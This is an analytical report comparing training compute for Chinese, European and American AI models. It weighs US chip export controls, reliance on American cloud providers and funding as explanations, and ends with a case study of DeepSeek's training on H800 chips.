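# Why Chinese and European AI models are trained with less compute: chip export controls or reliance on American cloud providers

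## What training compute is and what the two explanations claim

Training a large AI model means running one very long calculation on thousands of specialised chips, most of which come from the American company Nvidia. The amount of calculation is called training compute, and developers in China and Europe use less of it for their largest models than the leading American developers do. There are two common explanations. One is that US export controls, which require a licence to send advanced chips to China and some other destinations, prevent developers from getting the hardware. The other is that developers outside the US depend on computing capacity rented from American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Outsiders can calculate training compute at least roughly, but the method they use matters a good deal.

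### Two ways to count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is an addition or a multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, which looks almost the same, is a speed: the number of such operations a chip performs each second. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts only the operations that go into the final version of a system. Abandoned runs and small experiments are left out, and so is the work of answering users afterwards. (Epoch AI is a research group that keeps public databases of AI models and chips.)

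When a developer publishes the design of a model, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. Only "active" parameters count because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of the network for any given token, and the idle parts require no computation.

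When the hardware is known instead, the estimate is:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large runs.

Suppose a hypothetical model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1 trillion parameters would make the estimate twenty times too high. If the developer used 2,000 chips at 40% utilisation for 87 days, or 7.5 million seconds, and each chip had a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, the hardware calculation gives the same total. That calculation is 2,000 × 10^15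 × 0.4 × (7.5 × 10^6) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

In practice the two estimates rarely agree so closely. Someone who knew the chips and the number of days but not the utilisation could only place the total between 4.5 and 7.5 × 10^24 operations. Developers seldom publish utilisation (Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models in a study of why training compute grows), so Epoch prefers to count operations when it can. Even so, it treats the "confident" estimates in its database as accurate only to within a factor of three either way, "likely" ones to within ten, and "speculative" ones, which include OpenAI's GPT-4, to within about thirty. A twofold difference between the estimates for one Chinese and one American model may therefore be due to estimation error.

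For some secretive developers, Epoch estimates training compute from test scores, based on how much compute other models needed to do as well. These estimates are a poor guide here because they would be too high for a developer that got unusually good results from few chips.

The formula with the 6 also covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, pre-training took 90–99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Later stages, such as training a model to reason through problems, can now use significant compute too, so 6 × 10^24 is a minimum for the invented model's total training compute.

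### Why a small run need not mean few chips

Having fewer chips doesn't necessarily mean using less training compute, because a developer with half as many chips can train the same model by running them for twice as long. In the example, 1,000 chips would finish in 174 days. The delay is a disadvantage when competitors release new models every few months.

Developers also don't give all their chips to one run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 capacity about evenly between inference (running finished models for users) and research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company with 20,000 chips might well use 2,000 of them to train the invented model.

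Model size is also partly a commercial choice. A developer may train a small model so that it is cheap enough to serve to millions of people. Low training compute is evidence of a constraint only if the developer would have trained a larger model given more chips, which is hard to establish for either explanation.

Companies own a mixture of chips, so comparing their holdings requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two-thirds of an H100. US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*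 gives the H100 a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8).

Both units measure theoretical peak speed. They don't account for memory or how fast chips exchange data, though these also affect utilisation. Nvidia's H200, for example, counts as one H100-equivalent even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80.

### What the US rules restrict

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China and Macau of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The rule covered Nvidia's two best chips, the A100 and the H100. But it applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025)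 describes a series of such adjustments, each following a change in the rules.

BIS decided that the modified chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability. In October 2023, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of connection speed that had exempted them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a data-centre chip now needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, a little under a third of an H100's, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The lower threshold is meant to stop buyers from assembling large numbers of smaller modern chips.

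The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, through which chips might reach China. It applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they take delivery, a requirement that BIS restated in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. France and Germany are not on the list, so a French developer can buy H100s for a data centre in France without a licence, unless a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo is party to the deal. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to much of the world, but the US government dropped it before it took effect.

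The controls on chipmaking tools work more slowly. They are meant to keep China from making its own substitutes, most importantly Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the companion to the chip rule, lengthened the list of restricted machines, and the United States negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, which also make them, to align their controls. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

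The US has loosened its rules as well as tightened them. Nvidia began selling a much weaker chip, the H20, in China in February 2024. Epoch AI records a ban on it in April 2025, and BIS allowed sales again that August. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case licences for the H200. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this change could shrink the performance gap between the chips the US restricts and those it doesn't from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

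All these rules applied to the delivery of chips. Chinese companies could still legally use chips in someone else's data centre over a network (remote access) until BIS (2026) moved to restrict this in November 2026.

### The export-control explanation

According to the export-control explanation, a given developer would have had more or better chips without the US rules, and would have used them for larger training runs. Both parts must be true, so a company that could have bought twice as many chips but would have used them all to serve users is not evidence for this explanation.

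The export controls can lower several terms of the hardware formula at once. They reduce the number of chips a developer can buy and the peak speed of each chip. They may also reduce utilisation by slowing the connections between chips, in which case a Chinese company would get less training than an American company from the same number of H100-equivalents.

Export controls can limit Chinese companies' compute even if some chips get through. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. Even with smuggling on this scale, the export-control explanation holds as long as smuggled, rented and domestic chips together fall short of what Chinese companies would have bought on an open market. The explanation barely applies to French or German developers.

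### Three versions of reliance on American cloud

The cloud explanation is looser, because "reliance" can refer to three different claims:

- *Limited supply*: renting restricts how much capacity a developer can get, since the provider may keep chips for its own AI teams or for bigger customers.
- *Cut-off*: the provider, or the US government, can end the developer's access.
- *Crowding out*: renting stops a developer from building capacity of its own.

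Limited supply would explain the gap in training compute only if American cloud providers offered less capacity, or worse terms, to a customer in Paris than to one in San Francisco. The explanation is plausible because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's estimate, which leaves a developer that needs tens of thousands of chips with few places to go. But renting doesn't by itself keep a developer small, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their capacity from cloud partners. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.19 million, while Epoch AI's figure for SpaceXAI, whose parent company has its own data centres, was 615,000.

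Renting can raise training compute, as the invented model illustrates. Its training run took about 4.2 million chip-hours. One-year rentals of H100s fell to a little over $2 an hour during 2024, and at $2 an hour the run costs $8.4 million. Nvidia's average price for a chip of that generation was about $25,000, so the same money would have bought about 330 chips. The run would have taken seventeen months on those chips instead of three, even if electricity, buildings and the rest of the servers were free.

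The same calculation also supports part of the crowding-out explanation. After seventeen months of continuous use, the rent on a chip equals its purchase price, and AI chips typically last three to six years. A developer that trains without pause for years may therefore pay for its chips twice and own none. Buying them would have been a real alternative only if someone had been willing to lend it the money at the start.

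A cut-off is a real possibility. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The order concerned finished models rather than rented chips, so it is better evidence of the government's willingness to act than of any effect on training. A cut-off that hasn't happened could have reduced the compute used in past training runs only if developers held back because they feared it. This is therefore the weakest of the three claims as an explanation of today's gap, though it may be the most important one for policy.

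Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance legally trained models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. Renting let them get around the chip controls and use more training compute than they otherwise would have. Chinese companies can also rent from providers that aren't American, as Tencent did in a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider. That deal made Tencent dependent on American chips, but not on an American cloud provider. When the US government forbids a rental, the lost compute is better counted as an effect of export controls, since the provider is only where the rule is applied.

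### Money, and what would tell the explanations apart

The main alternative to both explanations is that Chinese and European developers have less money. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) warned in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that growing training costs could shut out all but the best-funded organisations. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. A company with a tenth of the income would probably train smaller models even if it could buy any chip from any seller.

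The three accounts do make different predictions:

| | Export controls | Reliance on American cloud | Lack of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Chinese developers lose ground after October 2022, and more after October 2023 | No break when the chip rules change; the gap follows rental contracts and shortages at providers | The gap follows investment and revenue |
| China against Europe | China loses ground because of the rules; Europe does not | Developers that rent from American companies lose ground in both places; those with their own chips do not | Poorly funded developers lose ground in both places; rich ones do not |
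| When access changes | Looser licences raise Chinese training compute; limits on remote access lower it | Moving to owned chips or another provider raises it; losing the contract lowers it | Easier access does little; a large investment does a lot |

Legal purchases and stockpiling weaken the timing test. Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 for a year after the first rule, and CSET expected them to rely on stockpiled chips for a while after the second. *Export Controls* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office, notes that BIS put its rules into force before public comment ended partly to prevent stockpiling. A Chinese model released in 2024 may well have been trained on chips its developer bought legally, so any break in the trend should come a year or two after the rules.

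Money is also hard to separate from the other two factors. A company short of chips can serve fewer paying customers, which lowers its revenue and makes it less attractive to investors, so export controls could be causing some of the apparent shortage of money in China. The most informative cases are therefore developers with plenty of money but restricted access to chips, and developers with unrestricted access to chips but little money.

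## How far Chinese and European models trail in training compute

The fullest record of the gap is an Epoch AI study that compared the growth of training compute in China with growth everywhere else. Epoch AI took a snapshot of its model database from 7 January 2025 and dropped entries missing a date or a compute estimate, which left 2,233 models, 485 of them Chinese. It counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in China. It put all other models, including European ones, in one comparison group, so the study has no separate result for Europe.

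Most of those models are small and don't show how large a training run the leading developers can manage. Epoch AI therefore kept only the "rolling top ten" of each group, the models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. From these it selected the language models released since 2018, including ones that also handle images or sound. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

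### Growth of 2.9 times a year against 4.8

Epoch AI plotted training compute on a logarithmic scale, where steady growth makes a straight line, and fitted a line to each group, allowing it to change slope or jump at no more than one date. The Chinese line changes slope in October 2021, after which compute grew by a factor of 2.9 a year. The other line has no break, and compute grew by a factor of 4.8 a year. At its own pace, China would have needed about two years to reach the other group's level at the time, so training runs on the other line were about eight times larger (2.9² ≈ 8.4).

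The growth rates depend on a close statistical call. To choose between candidate lines, Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. When two candidates scored within two points of each other, it turned to a second test, which checks how well a line predicts models left out of the fitting. If it had simply taken the best score each time, Chinese growth would have come out at 3.5 times a year and growth elsewhere at 4.3. It also tried using only the single largest model at any time instead of the top ten. Small differences in the rates compound quickly:

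| Version | China, growth per year | Elsewhere, growth per year | Widening of the gap over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred fit | 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 4.5 times |
| Best score only | 3.5 times | 4.3 times | 1.9 times |
| Largest model only | 3.1 times | 4.2 times | 2.5 times |

The gap widens in all three versions, but in one it doesn't quite double over three years, and in another it more than quadruples. The gap at the end of the period varies less. With growth of 3.5 times a year, China would have been about a year and a half behind instead of two years, and the gap in training compute would have been 6.5 times instead of 8.4 times.

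### A break before the controls

Growth in the training compute of Chinese models slowed a year before BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, and the best-scoring fit puts the break even earlier, in April 2021. If the controls had caused the slowdown, it should have come after they began, and probably a year or two after. Chinese developers therefore seem to have been on the slower path while they could still buy any Nvidia chip they could afford. This is a serious problem for the claim that export controls explain the whole gap, but much less of one for the weaker claim that something else opened the gap and the controls then kept it from closing.

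The study provides little evidence about the weaker claim. It allowed each line to break only once, so it could not have shown a second slowdown in 2023 as well as the first. Each segment of a line also had to cover at least ten models, so the study might have missed a slowdown that began in mid-2024 because too few models came after it. The data end fifteen months after the October 2023 rule, before most of the period in which the controls' effects should appear, given how long legal purchases and stockpiles last.

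The date of the break is also uncertain. When Epoch AI lowered the minimum from ten models to five, the line for the rest of the world also had a break, in late 2019. The estimates are accurate to within a factor of three at best, and coverage of Chinese models may be worse than coverage of others, so a few errors around 2021 could shift the Chinese break by some months. A shift of a year or more would require much more error, and the break comes no later than October 2022 in any of the study's fits.

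The fitting rules excluded downward jumps, so if the break came in April 2021, it must have been an upward jump, in which Chinese developers suddenly produced much larger models and then scaled up more slowly from that higher base. On that reading, the break marks the end of a burst of catching up and doesn't imply that anything started holding China back in 2021.

### The largest runs since then

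Later estimates still put the US well ahead, though the size of its lead depends on which models are compared. The table lists the largest training runs with published compute estimates, along with some better-known models. The confidence labels are from Epoch AI, with the one for Doubao-pro taken from its separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
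|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | xAI, US | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | xAI, US | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | OpenAI, US | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance, China | 2.5 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | Alibaba, China | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek, China | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident |

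Grok 4 used about twenty times as much training compute as Doubao-pro, while GPT-5 used only about four times as much as Qwen3-Max. The Grok 4 estimate is "speculative", which means it can be wrong by a factor of thirty, so Grok 4 might have used less compute than Doubao-pro. Grok 3 is a safer comparison because its estimate is "likely", which means it can be wrong by a factor of ten, and even a tenth of that estimate would exceed the figure for Doubao-pro.

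xAI's models are also odd ones to choose as the American standard. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, testers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Other American companies were putting a lot of their compute into experiments on training methods instead of into a single enormous run. A comparison with Grok 4 therefore shows what an American company could assemble, and overstates what its rivals thought worth using.

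Less is known about 2026. As of September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, though outsiders think Anthropic and OpenAI have since passed it. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 10^27 FLOP each for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. It assumes roughly 200,000 H100s, or the equivalent in Amazon's chips, running for three months at 40% utilisation, which works out at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Another LessWrong page, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives the same figure for the largest 2026 runs, so the two estimates may not be independent. The first estimate's inputs are typical sizes for the industry, not figures from either company.

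When the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it didn't say how many of the model's parameters are active or how much data it was trained on, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total (Kimi, 2026), nearly three times as many as its predecessor, K2. *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for K2, which works out to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If K3 used the same share of its parameters as K2 and trained on twice as many tokens, its training compute would be 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, still below Doubao-pro's. The share of active parameters is probably smaller than K2's, since Moonshot described the design as sparser. Moonshot also claimed 2.5 times as much improvement from a given amount of compute as in earlier runs.

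Training compute is even harder to estimate for European models. Mistral says its latest flagship, Large 4, has 52 billion active parameters, a count DemandSphere used to correct a lower figure in circulation. If Large 4 was trained on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a guess, in line with other recent models), training would have taken between 6 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is in the range of the better-documented Chinese models and well under a tenth of Grok 3's training compute. Large 4 may not be the largest European run, since an older model that used all its parameters for every token could have needed more compute.

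Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the compute estimates in Epoch AI's database of notable models as of August 2026 and finds that the US and China account for nearly all of the total. The sum leaves out any model without a numerical estimate, so a European model whose compute is unknown counts as zero. It also splits each model's compute equally among the countries it is assigned to. Because the database assigns Google DeepMind's models to both the US and the UK, half of their compute may be counted as British.

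Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) judges that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown, "though not dramatically so". The essay calls the evidence confusing, partly because the largest training runs in each country don't produce that country's best models. It guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute, including experiments and serving users, has stayed about the same. It expects little narrowing over the next two or three years because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China.

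### Estimates from test scores

All these comparisons are weakest on the American side. The size and training data of the models DeepSeek and Moonshot released are public, which is why several Chinese estimates are labeled "confident" or "likely". Epoch AI's table lists compute as "unknown" for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and also for Mistral Medium 3. Estimates of the gap between the leading models therefore often compare a fairly well-measured number with a guess.

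Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, which republishes the estimates, lists fallback methods that work from the hardware, the cost or the benchmark scores. Developers seldom say what hardware they used, so the first method often can't be applied. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found this lack of disclosure among both American and Chinese developers in the documentation of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform. Cost figures are vague too. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI derived a ninefold range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

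As a last resort, researchers can estimate training compute from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI did for 11 models in its trend study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Such estimates are too high for developers that get unusually good results from their compute. DeepSeek-R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's rough guess for o1 is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so imputing R1's compute from its benchmark results might have given a similar figure, ten times the one calculated from its published design. If American companies also get better scores than average from their compute, imputation overstates their compute and therefore the gap. This seems to matter little for the growth rates, since adding the 11 models made no noticeable difference to the main results.

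### Seven months behind in capability

Chinese models trail American ones less in ability than in training compute. Epoch AI measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It found that since 2023 an American model has always held the top score, and Chinese models have matched each new level an average of seven months later, with delays ranging from four to fourteen months.

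Scores from 2026 fit the average delay. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek's V4 149.7 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro 157.9. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the 8.2-point difference equals about seven months of progress. The margin of error on V4's score runs from 147 to 157, so the delay could be anywhere from one month to nine. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may have shortened it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, although Moonshot chose the benchmarks itself.

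Chinese models' seven-month lag is shorter than the compute gap would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which works out to about 2.6 times every seven months. If compute were the only factor, a Chinese model seven months behind its American rival would have used a bit more than a third as much compute. The trend lines for January 2025 imply a figure closer to an eighth.

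Some of the difference comes from learning from the leaders. A developer can copy published methods or train its own model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Epoch AI thinks distillation could cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold, and that the savings are largest on narrow sets of tests. A short capability lag is poor evidence that Chinese developers have all the chips they want, because they may just be managing well without them.

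### How many chips China has

The gap can also be estimated from how many chips each region has, without relying on what developers disclose about their models. Adding up the chips in known data centres is unlikely to give a good count, because the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds.

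The newsletter ChinaTalk tried counting the chips themselves in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, against about 20 million worldwide:

| Where the chips come from | Central estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Smuggled | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Made in China | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
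| Used remotely in other countries | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |

The figure for legal purchases is the most certain because the sellers are public companies. The figure for remotely accessed compute is the least certain and comes from a simulation based largely on reported data-centre projects in South-East Asia. For smuggled chips, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 is higher, but it notes that each estimate lies well within the other's range.

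The range for the total appears to come from adding up the four low ends and the four high ends, which makes it wider than necessary unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. However, ChinaTalk says it would be confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude. A companion article by Nick Corvino instead estimated the compute that China's models would need for training and for serving users, and reached nearly the same total. The two estimates were made independently and compared only afterwards.

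A reader's comment under the article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China, which excludes remotely accessed compute. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only about 800,000.

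Some other estimates of China's share are much lower, but most of them measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that was falling and that excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's newer work uses customs records to track where chips end up, and places about 10% of the compute added since 2022 in China and 72% in the US. ChinaTalk estimates China's share of the world's compute at 14%, or 9% without the chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

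China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power, according to a Taiwanese news article on the customs data (何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), which attributes the difference to weaker chip models and compliance with export controls. The H20 is the clearest example. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which together amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. They make up nearly half of all the legally bought compute, though the H20 is better suited to serving users than to training.

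A national total is also a poor guide to how much compute one developer can use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers don't own the chips they train on, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-equipped American labs together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic together were then using about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

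That comparison is dated, and the newer numbers are less favourable to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that world capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Deliveries of Google's own AI chips came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. 何 reports that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of the year.

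### Europe's share

Europe2031.ai's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on AI 2027's earlier forecast of the same name, assumes that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025. It forecasts that European AI data centres will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The decline in Europe's share may not be real, because geopolitique.eu's *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025) put the share at 4–5% in February 2025, and the US share at about 70%. The two estimates of Europe's share in early 2025 differ by more than the supposed fall.

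Europe's 5% is a share of electrical power, a measure that overstates the computing capacity of countries with inefficient chips. China's share by that measure is 11.5%, more than twice Europe's. In H100-equivalents, Europe2031.ai puts China at only about 5%, level with Europe, but that figure counts only chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled or rented ones.

Europe's figure is generous in a different way, because it counts all data centres in Europe, whoever owns them. European cloud companies had less than 5% of the market in early 2025, according to geopolitique.eu, so much of the hardware may belong to American providers and serve customers anywhere. A developer in Paris could buy H100s without a licence throughout this period, yet Europe ended up with no more computing power than China, and possibly only half as much.

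## DeepSeek: training on restricted and reduced Nvidia chips

DeepSeek is the strongest single case for the export-control explanation. Liang Wenfeng founded the Hangzhou start-up in 2023 with backing from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on its own cluster, so an American cloud provider can't have limited their training compute. Lack of money is also a less obvious explanation than it is for most start-ups, because a billionaire funded the company.

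The cluster consisted of H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy the first US rules. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames errors in those rules for letting the H800 through, and argues that the chip "enabled DeepSeek's rise". The H800 can therefore be cited as evidence that the controls held DeepSeek back or that they failed to do so.

### Two counts of V3's training compute

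DeepSeek released V3, a language model, in December 2024 with an unusually detailed account of its training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The other method estimates compute from chip time. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for 54 days of pre-training, a total of 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Nvidia had slowed the H800's links to other chips but not the arithmetic that AI training relies on, so its peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 10^15 FLOP/s, like the H100's. At 30–50% utilisation, Epoch AI's usual range for large runs, the total is between 2.9 and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The first count falls within that range and matches this one if utilisation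 was 34%.

The agreement makes the estimate look slightly more reliable than it is, because most of the heavy arithmetic in V3's training used 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Measured against that higher peak speed, utilisation was only 17%. Someone who knew the chip-hours and the number format but assumed a normal utilisation would have estimated 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, roughly two or three times too high.

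The later stages took only 119,000 chip-hours to extend the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek put the cost of the full 2.788 million chip-hours at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it isn't the total cost of developing V3.

DeepSeek trained V3 for 54 days on 2,048 H800s, and could have doubled the training compute by running the same chips for three and a half months. It may have had good reasons to stop at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the chips didn't force it to, so chip scarcity doesn't fully explain why V3 used so little compute. It was partly DeepSeek's decision.

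### Working around slow links

Slow links are especially a problem for a mixture-of-experts model like V3. DeepSeek spread the model's experts across groups of eight servers with eight chips each, and each token had to reach eight experts. Moving the data between servers would have taken about as long as the calculations, so without a workaround the chips would have been idle much of the time.

DeepSeek's main remedy was a schedule called DualPipe. It splits the work into chunks and pairs them so that a chip calculates on one chunk while the data for another is in transit, but the cluster has to hold two copies of the model's parameters.

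DeepSeek also sent each token to at most four servers, because servers exchanged data with each other at only 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 between chips in the same server. A token crossed the slower network to reach a server, and the faster links inside then carried it to the right experts.

Using 8-bit numbers also helped, since they take up half as much memory and network bandwidth as 16-bit ones. But rounding errors can pile up. DeepSeek found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products of 8-bit numbers, so its engineers moved the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip every 128 elements. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

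Not all of this engineering was a response to the US rules. Links between servers are also much slower than links within them in clusters of unmodified chips, and DeepSeek's engineers say DualPipe saves time even where communication is light. The slower links can also explain only a small part of the gap in compute. If H100s had raised V3's utilisation from 34% to 50%, the top of Epoch AI's range, the same chip-hours would have yielded 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 45% more, whereas the gap between the Chinese and non-Chinese trend lines is eightfold. If export controls explain most of DeepSeek's shortfall, they must have done so by limiting the number of chips it could get.

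### R1 and o1

R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, is V3 with further training in reasoning. It took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a fifth more than V3 alone. That is a tenth of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI guesses for OpenAI's o1, a comparable American model.

The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute. Epoch AI had to infer GPT-4o's compute from benchmark scores in its trend study, which may have made the guess too high. If the reasoning training used a lot of compute, the guess is too low. Ten to one is still the best available ratio, but it is too uncertain to support a precise claim about how much the controls limited DeepSeek.

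### What Liang has said about chips and money

The best-attested evidence on whether DeepSeek lacked money is how much of his own Liang put into it. *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) reports that the company relied entirely on his personal wealth until June 2026. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang) reports that he then put 20 billion yuan, or roughly $3 billion, into its first outside funding round. At about $25,000 for an H100, that sum would buy nearly 120,000 chips, though servers and buildings would use up much of it. Liang may have had less to spend in 2024, or been less willing to spend it. Even so, it is hard to argue that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips because it could not afford more.

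Most of what is known about Liang's views on chips comes from a leaked transcript of his four-hour meeting with investors, which spread across the Chinese internet in July 2026. Neither he nor DeepSeek had confirmed it when Zhang wrote about minutes of the meeting that the Chinese outlet Yicai had seen. Bloomberg hadn't verified it either, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). An English version, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, carries a warning that its source is unofficial. These accounts may all go back to one document, so their agreement proves little.

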